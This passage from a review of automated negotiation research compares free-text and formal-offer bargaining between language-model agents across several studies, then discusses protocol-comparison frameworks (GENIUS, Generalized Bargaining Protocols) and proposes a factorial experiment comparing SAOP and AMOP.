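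Developers can add negotiation rules to A2A themselves. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), version 1.0.1 allows extensions with new data and new states. The four official example extensions deal with matters such as timestamps and tracing. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol comes closer to supporting bargaining, with message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering.

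Agents can also agree on a format as they go. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora, a system in which agents begin in natural language, write down a shared format for a recurring task and handle later exchanges with ordinary code. Two firms could discuss their first pump order in natural language and place the next hundred with fixed messages.

A gateway between the agents can enforce a message format. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) presents one that checks contract-net and alternating-offers messages before delivering them. It was tested with 5 to 12 scripted programs, which exchanged messages within milliseconds, so the test measured the gateway's speed but not whether language models would keep to its format.

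### Formal offers in a two-issue trade

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the effect of the format directly. Two agents divided two issues, A and B, of 100 units each. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the issue it prefers, their total welfare is 400. If they split both issues evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum. The task therefore shows whether agents settle for a division that looks fair but lowers total welfare. The researchers also prepared versions with other values.

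They compared three conditions:

- In free conversation, the agents only knew that they should find a division both could accept, within a limit on messages.
- With formal offers, every message had to be an offer, an acceptance of a particular offer or an exit, with set fields for details such as the turn number.
- With formal offers and checking, a program also examined each message before delivery and returned invalid ones to the sender.

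Each condition ran 30 times with each of two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, and each model negotiated only with itself. Meta released them in July 2024 and April 2025, and both are far behind current models. Llama 3.1 8B was small even at its release. Efficiency in the table is the welfare achieved as a share of the maximum, averaged over the runs that ended in agreement.

| Model | Condition | Runs ending in agreement | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
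|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal offers | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal offers, checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal offers | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal offers, checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

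The gain in agreement is small. Llama 4 Scout failed to agree in two of its 30 free conversations and in none of its 60 runs with formal offers. If the format made no difference, both failures would fall among the free conversations by chance about one time in nine.

Formal offers barely improved the efficiency of Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed close to that of an even split. With formal offers, Llama 4 Scout moved about a third of the way from an even split to the best possible deal, a gain too large to put down to chance. But the design gave agents in free conversation no prompt to look for trades between the issues, and if the agents making formal offers did receive one, it could account for some of the gain.

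Albayaydh and Zhao regard lower variance as the clearest benefit of checking. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083, but formal offers without checking had first raised it above its level in free conversation. For Llama 4 Scout, the fall from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance. Checking had no clear effect on average efficiency for either model.

The checker's published rules are also flawed. They forbid the shares that the two agents request in their latest offers from adding up to more than the whole of any issue. If one agent asks for 80% of A, the other can then ask for at most 20%, so no legal counter-offer is better for its sender than accepting. The checker also flags any offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, which describes an ordinary concession. Albayaydh and Zhao don't report how often the checker stepped in, so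 it is unclear how much these rules affected the results.

### Agreements that the software missed

Albayaydh and Zhao measured a 90% agreement rate for Llama 3.1 8B in free conversation after fixing their parser, the program that extracted the result from the text, and rerunning the test. They read the three remaining failures themselves. An early run had put the rate at only 70%, which exaggerated the advantage of formal offers, and much of that gap came from parser errors.

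In one of the three failures, the agents had clearly agreed on a division but never used ACCEPT, which the parser required. In another, ACCEPT appeared on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In the third, an agent added ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal, so the model made a mistake as well as the parser. Counting the first two as agreements gives 29 successes in 30. The researchers report no such audit of Llama 4 Scout's two failures, which might also include a missed agreement.

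In a real market, an error like this could leave one firm shipping goods while the other firm's system recorded no sale. Formal acceptances prevent this mistake, which may be a stronger reason to use them than the small measured gain in agreement.

### An auction and a three-party task

The same researchers ran a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. As the bidder with a value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

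The right bidder won every time, because even a bid of 75 beats 65. Llama 3.1 8B therefore lost nothing by bidding inaccurately, but it could have lost to rivals with values closer to 90. An operator that checked only who won would have seen no difference between the two models. Llama 4 Scout's perfect record comes from repeating one set of values, so it may not carry over to other auctions. The parser also caused trouble here, because at first it took the first number in the model's reply as the bid, even when that number was part of the model's reasoning.

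In a third task, three agents had to divide five indivisible jobs, each knowing only its own costs. They agreed in one of 24 runs, with an efficiency of 52.2%. All three had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model. The result can't be used to compare formats, because a gap in the code gave every condition the same strict instructions. The researchers also ran out of model calls before starting the two structured conditions. They had not saved the transcripts, so they could only infer the causes from the code.

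### Numbers without conversation

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared free text with numerical offers in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. Each of four OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times, and the researchers took the human results from an earlier experiment.

| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Turns, free text | Turns, numbers only |
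|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Removing free conversation changed the median price by at most $500 and shortened negotiations by about half a turn. In both formats, people settled near the middle, while the typical seller using GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. Some models revealed the seller's lowest acceptable price early in free text, against their instructions. They could also reveal it in a numbers-only format by offering that price.

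When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, conversation can improve little, because every price between their limits creates the same total welfare. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small OpenAI models released between July 2024 and April 2025, before GPT-6.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a larger test with a supply contract. A buyer orders goods that cost the seller 30 each to make, then resells them at 60 each. The contract sets a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The agents take turns for up to ten rounds and know each other's discount factors.

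The researchers used three models from each of three companies:

| Tier | Alibaba | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
| Middle | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| Baseline | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |

The flagship models date from late 2025 and are about a year old. In 2,160 negotiations, the agents could send messages with their offers. In another 2,160, they could only make numerical offers and accept or reject them. Failed negotiations count as zero in the efficiency figures.

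| | Offers with messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Efficiency, all models | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Efficiency, flagships | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Efficiency, baseline models | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Messages helped the agents reach a deal but hardly improved the deals themselves. Efficiency divided by the agreement rate was about 96% in both formats. The flagship models lost very little without messages.

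Messages did affect who gained. Without them, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Results also shifted towards buyers for GPT-4o-mini, but towards sellers for Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro. The other five models showed no detectable change. An operator that bans conversation could therefore help buyers or sellers without intending to, depending on which models firms use.

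Formal fields also left some ambiguity. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment.

### Private information, delay and loss-making deals

Liang and Xu compared these agents with an equilibrium in which talks last 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took more than twice as many rounds, partly because sellers handled the buyer's private information crudely. In the equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, but the agents proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. Buyers that moved first largely revealed their demand, asking for an average of 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low.

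The extra rounds reduced the agents' gains. After discounting, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. When the researchers removed discounting from the instructions and payoffs, talks lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, while efficiency measured without discounting stayed about the same.

The agents also divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer should have received about 13% but got 40.2%. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 70.9%.

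Some agents accepted contracts on which they could expect to lose money, against their instructions. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, 0.6% of those between middle-tier models and none between flagships. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 36.2%. A format checker between the agents can't catch this mistake, because it has no data on what a contract is worth to each side. Each firm would have to check the profit itself before its agent accepts, which is much easier when the terms are formal.

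### Talking before acting

Conversation matters far more when agents have no other way to coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought materials from a shared stock for their own private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the stock, both got nothing. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, about a generation behind current ones.

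| Conflict between the agents' goals | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

These gains are much larger than in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations because the silent agents here had to act without any exchange, while theirs could still learn from each other's offers. The experiment therefore shows the value of communication in general, not of free text over formal offers.

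Even after talking, pairs with strongly conflicting goals asked for too much in 24.7% of rounds. Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information, but pairs settled for even splits, stuck to early proposals or lost track of what they had promised. A protocol could prevent this overspending by having agents accept a complete joint plan, which the system then carries out.

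### Tests on stronger models

The flagship models Liang and Xu tested are the strongest used in these direct comparisons of free text and formal offers. Tests on newer models usually keep the format constant and vary something else.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a scripted opponent. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Each move combined a formal price with a message, and agents could not withdraw concessions. All the models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in more than 93% of the negotiations where one was possible, but their share of the gain ranged from 52% to 69%.

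Every model earned less when the opponent's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they gave few. The difference ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, though for four models it was within the margin of error. The messages had no effect on the opponent's prices, so an agent that ignored them should have lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led agents to concede too much. For an operator selling a standard item, this is a reason to leave messages out.

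If agents exchange only prices, a language model may not be the best choice. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in a freight market where they made formal offers and could not withdraw concessions. They did significantly worse than the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest raw profit on its side of the market, but not by a significant margin. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a trading partner only 2.5% of the time, because it often exceeded the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-processor workstation. These models are well behind the best available, and faster hardware would have helped.

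*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest models and varies how much agents know about each other. The ten models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are close to the current frontier.

In one task, two agents alternated price offers, and the last message could only accept or reject. With a limit of two messages, the opening agent made the only offer. When GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's price limits, sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. With six messages, these shares moved to 74.5% and 32.6%. Deals between copies of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 also became much more even. In theory, the extra messages should not change the split, because the opening agent still makes the last offer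 and delay does not reduce the gain. Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the theory, with sellers taking 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they responded.

In another task, agents traded two resources by exchanging up to eight messages and formal offers. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gain when each agent knew only which resource the other preferred. When they knew the exact values, this fell to 90.8%, because agents more often countered a good offer with one that raised their own gain but lowered the total. Claude Sonnet 5 instead improved from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. Results were nearly optimal when a mediator used the exact values to propose trades that maximised the total gain.

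Longer conversations can partly make up for agents not knowing each other's values. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased their gains by 30.6 percentage points, compared with only 2.8 points when they already knew each other's exact values.

Agents in a sealed auction cannot adjust their prices after submitting them. Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each submit one price. When the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gain and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and many offers no longer met the asking prices. The gain fell to 64.1% of the possible total for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.1% for Grok 4.7.

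## How protocols are compared and why results are hard to combine

Erdogan and colleagues' auction results depend on both the rules of the auction and how particular models bid. Every experiment on protocols has this problem, because researchers can measure a protocol only by having agents use it, and programmers usually write and tune an agent's strategy for one protocol.

The next table uses invented figures to show how this can mislead. It compares SAOP, where agents respond in turn to the latest offer, with AMOP, where they vote on everyone's offers. The basic strategy is the same throughout, with one version tuned for each protocol. The figures are average utilities per agent.

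| Version of the strategy | Under SAOP | Under AMOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for SAOP | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Tuned for AMOP | 0.71 | 0.76 |

A researcher who had only the first version would find SAOP better by 0.05, and one who had only the second would find AMOP better by the same amount. If each protocol were tested with the version tuned for it, the difference would be 0.01. The two real comparisons of SAOP with this kind of voting disagreed, and neither included strategies tuned for voting.

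Equilibrium analysis avoids the problem by assuming ideal players, who adapt fully to each set of rules. But when a protocol has several equilibria, as the double auction does, the analysis doesn't show which one agents will reach, and real agents may not play any of them.

### How much the choice of agents matters

Results depend on the choice of agents even when the protocol stays the same. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) analysed the 2022 ANAC league, where 19 agents negotiated in pairs under alternating offers. Each negotiation used a newly generated scenario and had a 60-second limit, and a failed negotiation scored zero.

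The agents' ranking depended on the measure. ChargingBoul had the highest average utility for itself, 0.739, but came sixth for social welfare. AgentFish came second for social welfare but 16th for its own utility, because it agreed to almost everything.

The ranking also depended on who else took part. Renting worked out the winner by individual utility in each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more of these agents. Every agent won at least 50 groups, though some were very small. ChargingBoul won about two thirds of the groups it belonged to. The ranking also changed when Renting erased what the agents had stored from earlier negotiations, with DreamTeam109Agent falling from third place to 17th.

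When an experiment compares protocols using two or three strategies, a different selection of strategies could easily reverse a small difference between the protocols. Researchers also study a narrow range of protocols. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers negotiations over the terms of cloud services, found that two protocols dominate the literature. One is Rubinstein's alternating offers, and the other comes from WS-Agreement Negotiation, a technical specification for service contracts.

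### The negotiation handbook

Marsa-Maestre and colleagues wanted to replace scattered results with a "negotiation handbook", a set of rules for choosing a protocol to suit a given problem. They compared the existing evidence to apples and oranges, because each research group tested its own protocol on its own scenarios. Their plan had four parts:

- a generator that creates scenarios with chosen properties
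- measures that describe how scenarios differ
- a testbed, GENIUS, for running protocols on them
- a shared repository, including a website called Negowiki, for scenarios and results

Once enough researchers had uploaded results, anyone could search them for links between the properties of a scenario and the performance of a protocol.

The generator works backwards. Researchers usually write each agent's utility function first and then estimate which contracts are Pareto optimal, which is difficult when issues affect each other's value. The generator starts from the combinations of utilities that the researcher wants and the number of contracts that should produce each one. It then builds utility functions to match. In one example, two issues with ten values each give 100 possible contracts:

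| Number of contracts | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 37 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher knows before any negotiation starts that the highest possible social welfare is 1.6 and that 34 contracts are Pareto optimal. The generator can also put the 16 best contracts next to each other or scatter them. If they are together, an agent that finds one can find the others by making small changes to it. Scattering them makes the search harder without changing how much the agents' interests conflict, so a researcher can test the effects of search difficulty and conflicting interests separately.

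The measures fall into three groups. Structural measures describe how hard it is for an agent to find contracts that suit it. One example is how often an agent reaches its best contract by accepting only improvements. Relational measures describe how well the agents' preferences fit together. In the pump sale, for example, 6 of the 15 outcomes are acceptable to both agents and 7 are Pareto optimal. Contextual measures describe how well agents can predict each other's preferences and behaviour, for instance from earlier negotiations.

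Some of the measures need more work. One is supposed to show how strongly two issues, i and j, depend on each other. The version in the workshop proceedings *ACAN2011* compares the information that each issue gives about utility U separately with the information they give together:

ε = (I(i;U) + I(j;U)) / I(i,j;U) − 1

An ε of 0 means that the separate amounts add up to the joint amount, which suggests that the issues are independent, but it can also occur when they depend strongly on each other. In the pump contract, the optional clauses for sensors and remote maintenance are valuable together and harmful separately. The four possible contracts give the buyer four different utilities, so each clause provides one bit of information and the two together provide two bits, which makes ε 0. For two unrelated clauses that each add 0.1 to utility, ε is −1/3, because the two contracts with only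 one clause have the same utility, which therefore doesn't show which clause is included. Grouping similar utilities before the calculation would change these figures, but a handbook rule based on this measure could still recommend the wrong protocol.

### What the project found

The 2014 paper describes the tools and leaves comparisons of protocols for later. At the time, GENIUS supported only alternating offers between two agents with additive utilities, so it could not run most of the comparisons needed for the handbook.

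An earlier paper by Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and Klein, published in *ACAN2011*, does compare two protocols, using an early version of the generator. In the similarity-based protocol, agents concede over time and look for contracts similar to the other side's offers. The region-based protocol is designed for utility functions with many peaks. As a benchmark, a search program that knew both utility functions looked for the best contract. Each figure below is the average share of the highest possible welfare over 100 negotiations, 10 for each of 10 sets of utility functions. In these scenarios, 5% of contracts were Pareto optimal.

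| Scenario | Similarity-based | Region-based | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged utilities, one agent's gain is the other's loss | 21.5% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Rugged utilities, large joint gains possible | 90.5% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Smooth utilities, one agent's gain is the other's loss | 58.0% | 64.5% | 98% |
| Smooth utilities, large joint gains possible | 98.0% | 95.5% | 100% |

In the most competitive scenarios, which the table leaves out, both protocols scored zero.

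The researchers conclude that the region-based protocol is better for rugged utilities and the similarity-based one for smooth utilities. Their results support this only weakly. Even with the smoothest utilities, when 5% of contracts were Pareto optimal, the region-based protocol led in three of the four settings where either protocol scored above zero. Across all 20 settings with that share, it led in 11, the similarity-based protocol led in four, and they tied in five. When the share rose to 20%, each led in ten settings. The region-based protocol may therefore have an advantage when good contracts are rare. But each protocol ran with its own strategy and default settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the strategies.

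The 2014 paper did not lead to a handbook. Mohammad cites it as an early statement of the goal of matching protocols to scenarios and writes that researchers never achieved that goal. Jonker and Aydoğan, who co-wrote the paper, later used GENIUS to compare SAOP and AMOP. But separate experiments like theirs do not produce the large, consistent set of results that the handbook's rules were supposed to be based on.

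### A common language for protocols

Mohammad argues that researchers have been writing new strategies for alternating offers when they should have been looking for better protocols. Mohammad prefers protocols in which the best strategy is a simple one, such as honest bidding in a second-price auction.

The argument draws on the success of auction theory. Researchers can describe an auction by two rules, one for who gets the item and one for how much each bidder pays. This common format let them search systematically for auctions with good properties. Mohammad also says that traditional ascending auctions lack the second-price auction's good properties, but this goes too far, because open bidding can give the same result.

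Mohammad proposes Generalized Bargaining Protocols (GBP) as a similar format for bargaining. A negotiation has one or more threads. In each thread, one agent, the owner, makes offers, and one or more others respond by selecting the outcomes they would accept. Each thread also has a tentative agreement, which starts empty. The table shows the parts of a GBP and how to write the two-agent alternating offers protocol (AOP) in these terms.

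| Part | What it decides | Setting for AOP |
|---|---|---|
| Offer and response sizes | How many outcomes an agent can offer or select at once | One |
| Assignment rule | Which threads exist and who owns them | Two threads, one for each agent |
| Responders rule | Who responds in each thread | The other agent |
| Activation rule | Which owner makes the next offer | The owners take turns |
| Filtering rule | Which outcomes the owner may offer | Any outcome |
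| Update rule | How responses change the tentative agreement | An offer becomes the tentative agreement if the responder selects it |
| Evaluation rule | When the negotiation ends in agreement | As soon as either thread has a tentative agreement |

In the pump sale, the activation rule would activate the buyer's thread first. Suppose the buyer offers €1,200 with delivery in one week and the seller selects nothing. The tentative agreement stays empty, so the negotiation continues under the evaluation rule, and the activation rule activates the seller's thread. If the seller then offers €1,300 and the buyer selects it, that offer becomes the tentative agreement and the negotiation ends. An agent can leave the negotiation by making an empty offer.

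Small changes to the table produce other protocols. Raising the offer size to k gives the protocol in which agents send several packages at once, and changing only the filtering, update and evaluation rules can produce TAU. A researcher could therefore change one rule, keep the others the same and see what difference it makes. NegMAS already includes TAU's evaluation rule as a separate piece of code, which would make such tests easier to build.

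The framework also covers mediated protocols based on a single text if the mediator makes the offers and the agents only select. It would have to be extended to handle graded votes, such as strong and weak acceptances. It describes offers and selections, so it does not cover free conversation between language models.

GBP makes protocols easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose which strategies to test them with. Mohammad proposes looking for protocols with a known equilibrium strategy and judging each protocol by the results of that strategy. Mohammad also considers it highly unlikely that one protocol could be best in every scenario, and suggests looking for a protocol for each type of scenario instead.

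### Scores for designers and agents

The designer of a marketplace and the agents in it may want different things, so Mohammad gives them separate scores. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its expected gain and its privacy.

The designer's score multiplies five measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Rationality is the share of negotiations that leave no agent worse off than it would be without a deal.
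- Completeness is the share of negotiations that end in agreement when a mutually beneficial deal exists.
- Optimality rises as outcomes get closer to the Pareto frontier.
- Fairness rises as outcomes get closer to the nearest of several standard bargaining solutions, such as Nash's or Kalai's.
- Welfare is the sum of the agents' gains over their reservation values.

When scores are multiplied, a protocol can't make up for a complete failure on one measure by doing well on the others. A protocol that scored 0 for fairness and 1 for everything else would get 0 overall, while an average would give it 0.8.

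But the product can give the same score to protocols with different weaknesses. Suppose one protocol always produces the highest possible welfare but divides it unevenly, so it scores 0.64 for fairness and 1 on the other measures. Another produces an ideal deal in 80% of negotiations and no deal in the rest. If optimality and fairness count only completed deals, it scores 1 on those two measures and 0.8 for both completeness and welfare. Both protocols have a designer score of 0.64. A hospital that urgently needs supplies would probably choose the first, while a firm with plenty of other suppliers might choose the second.

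The second protocol's failures count twice in its designer score, under completeness and welfare. If they also scored zero for optimality and fairness, the designer score would fall to about 0.41, even though the negotiations would be the same. The fairness measure also doesn't show which bargaining solution a protocol reaches, so two protocols can both score 1 with different solutions.

The designer's score also leaves out speed. Without a deadline, TAU would lose no points for making agents send five million wasted offers before their first serious one. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the five measures separately, along with the time and number of messages. They could then rule out any protocol if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, and let designers choose among the rest.

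### The missing comparisons

Four kinds of comparison would do most to fill the gaps between the existing experiments:

- **Protocol, strategy and type of deadline together.** The experiments by Aydoğan and colleagues and by Festen can't separate the effects of the rules, the strategies and the clock.
- **Larger groups.** Both experiments had three agents. Zheng and colleagues tested up to nine, but under one protocol, and Romero and colleagues' groups of four compared negotiation with and without a mediator. Voting under AMOP takes longer as groups grow, so its results with three agents may not carry over.
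- **Partial beliefs.** Mohammad notes that most recent research assumes agents know either only their own preferences or everyone's, while real agents usually know something in between. Erdogan and colleagues did vary this knowledge for language models, but they used different tasks for different protocols.
- **Strategies retrained for each protocol.** Renting describes programs that adjust a strategy's settings automatically by training it against chosen opponents and scenarios. Researchers could use such programs to give every protocol the same amount of tuning.

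A language model can read the rules of a new protocol and start negotiating without being retrained. Albayaydh and Zhao followed the example of ANAC but replaced its hand-written strategies with language models. However, a model's training data may contain far more haggling than voting, and a small difference in the instructions can favour one protocol. Researchers would still need to tune the prompts for each protocol with equal care.

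### A fair test of SAOP and AMOP

One experiment could cover all four gaps for two protocols. It would have six factors with two options each:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Protocol | SAOP or AMOP |
| Strategy | Concession over time, or learning from offers and votes |
| Tuning | For SAOP or for AMOP |
| Deadline | Three minutes, or a fixed number of offers |
| Group size | Three or six agents |
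| Beliefs | Own preferences only, or also each other agent's most important issue |

This gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or cells. The researchers would tune each version of a strategy on a separate set of scenarios, with the same number of practice negotiations for both protocols. In the main tests, all the agents in a group would use the same version. When the number of offers is limited, they would concede according to the share of offers used.

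The main comparison is between SAOP with agents tuned for SAOP and AMOP with agents tuned for AMOP. There are 16 such comparisons, one for each combination of strategy, deadline, group size and beliefs. In the remaining cells, agents use a version tuned for the other protocol. Those results would show how much an unfair choice of strategy can distort the comparison.

Both protocols should face the same scenarios, with the agents in the same order, so that the researchers can compare them scenario by scenario. Repeating a few scenarios many times would not be enough, because the results might apply only to those scenarios. The number of different scenarios needed in each cell is roughly

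n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s/δ)²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the protocols across scenarios, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the researchers accept. Suppose they want to detect a difference of 0.02 in average utility per agent, and s is 0.1. For a 90% chance of detecting it, z₂ is 1.28. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 16 comparisons below 5%, z₁ is about 2.96. The formula then gives about 450 scenarios per cell, or 28,800 negotiations in all. The value of s is a guess, so the researchers should first estimate it in a small trial.

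That sample would easily detect differences as large as those Aydoğan and colleagues reported, which averaged about 0.04 to 0.08 per agent. Festen's difference in total utility was only about 0.002 per agent. Detecting a difference that small would take a hundred times as many scenarios, and few designers would choose a protocol because of it.

The experiment should also check whether agents would keep using the strategies that produce good results. Klein and colleagues' annealing agents, for example, had a reason to switch to hill-climbing. For each of the 32 cells where the tuning matches the protocol, the researchers could rerun the same 450 scenarios with one agent using the other strategy, also tuned for that protocol. If that agent regularly earned more by switching, the original result would be a poor guide to how self-interested agents would behave.

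These checks would add 14,400 negotiations, for a total of 43,200. At three minutes each, all 43,200 would take about 2,160 hours of computing if run one at a time, or less than a day on 100 machines. Renting's main analysis used 427,500 negotiations of up to a minute each, which could have taken more than 7,000 hours.
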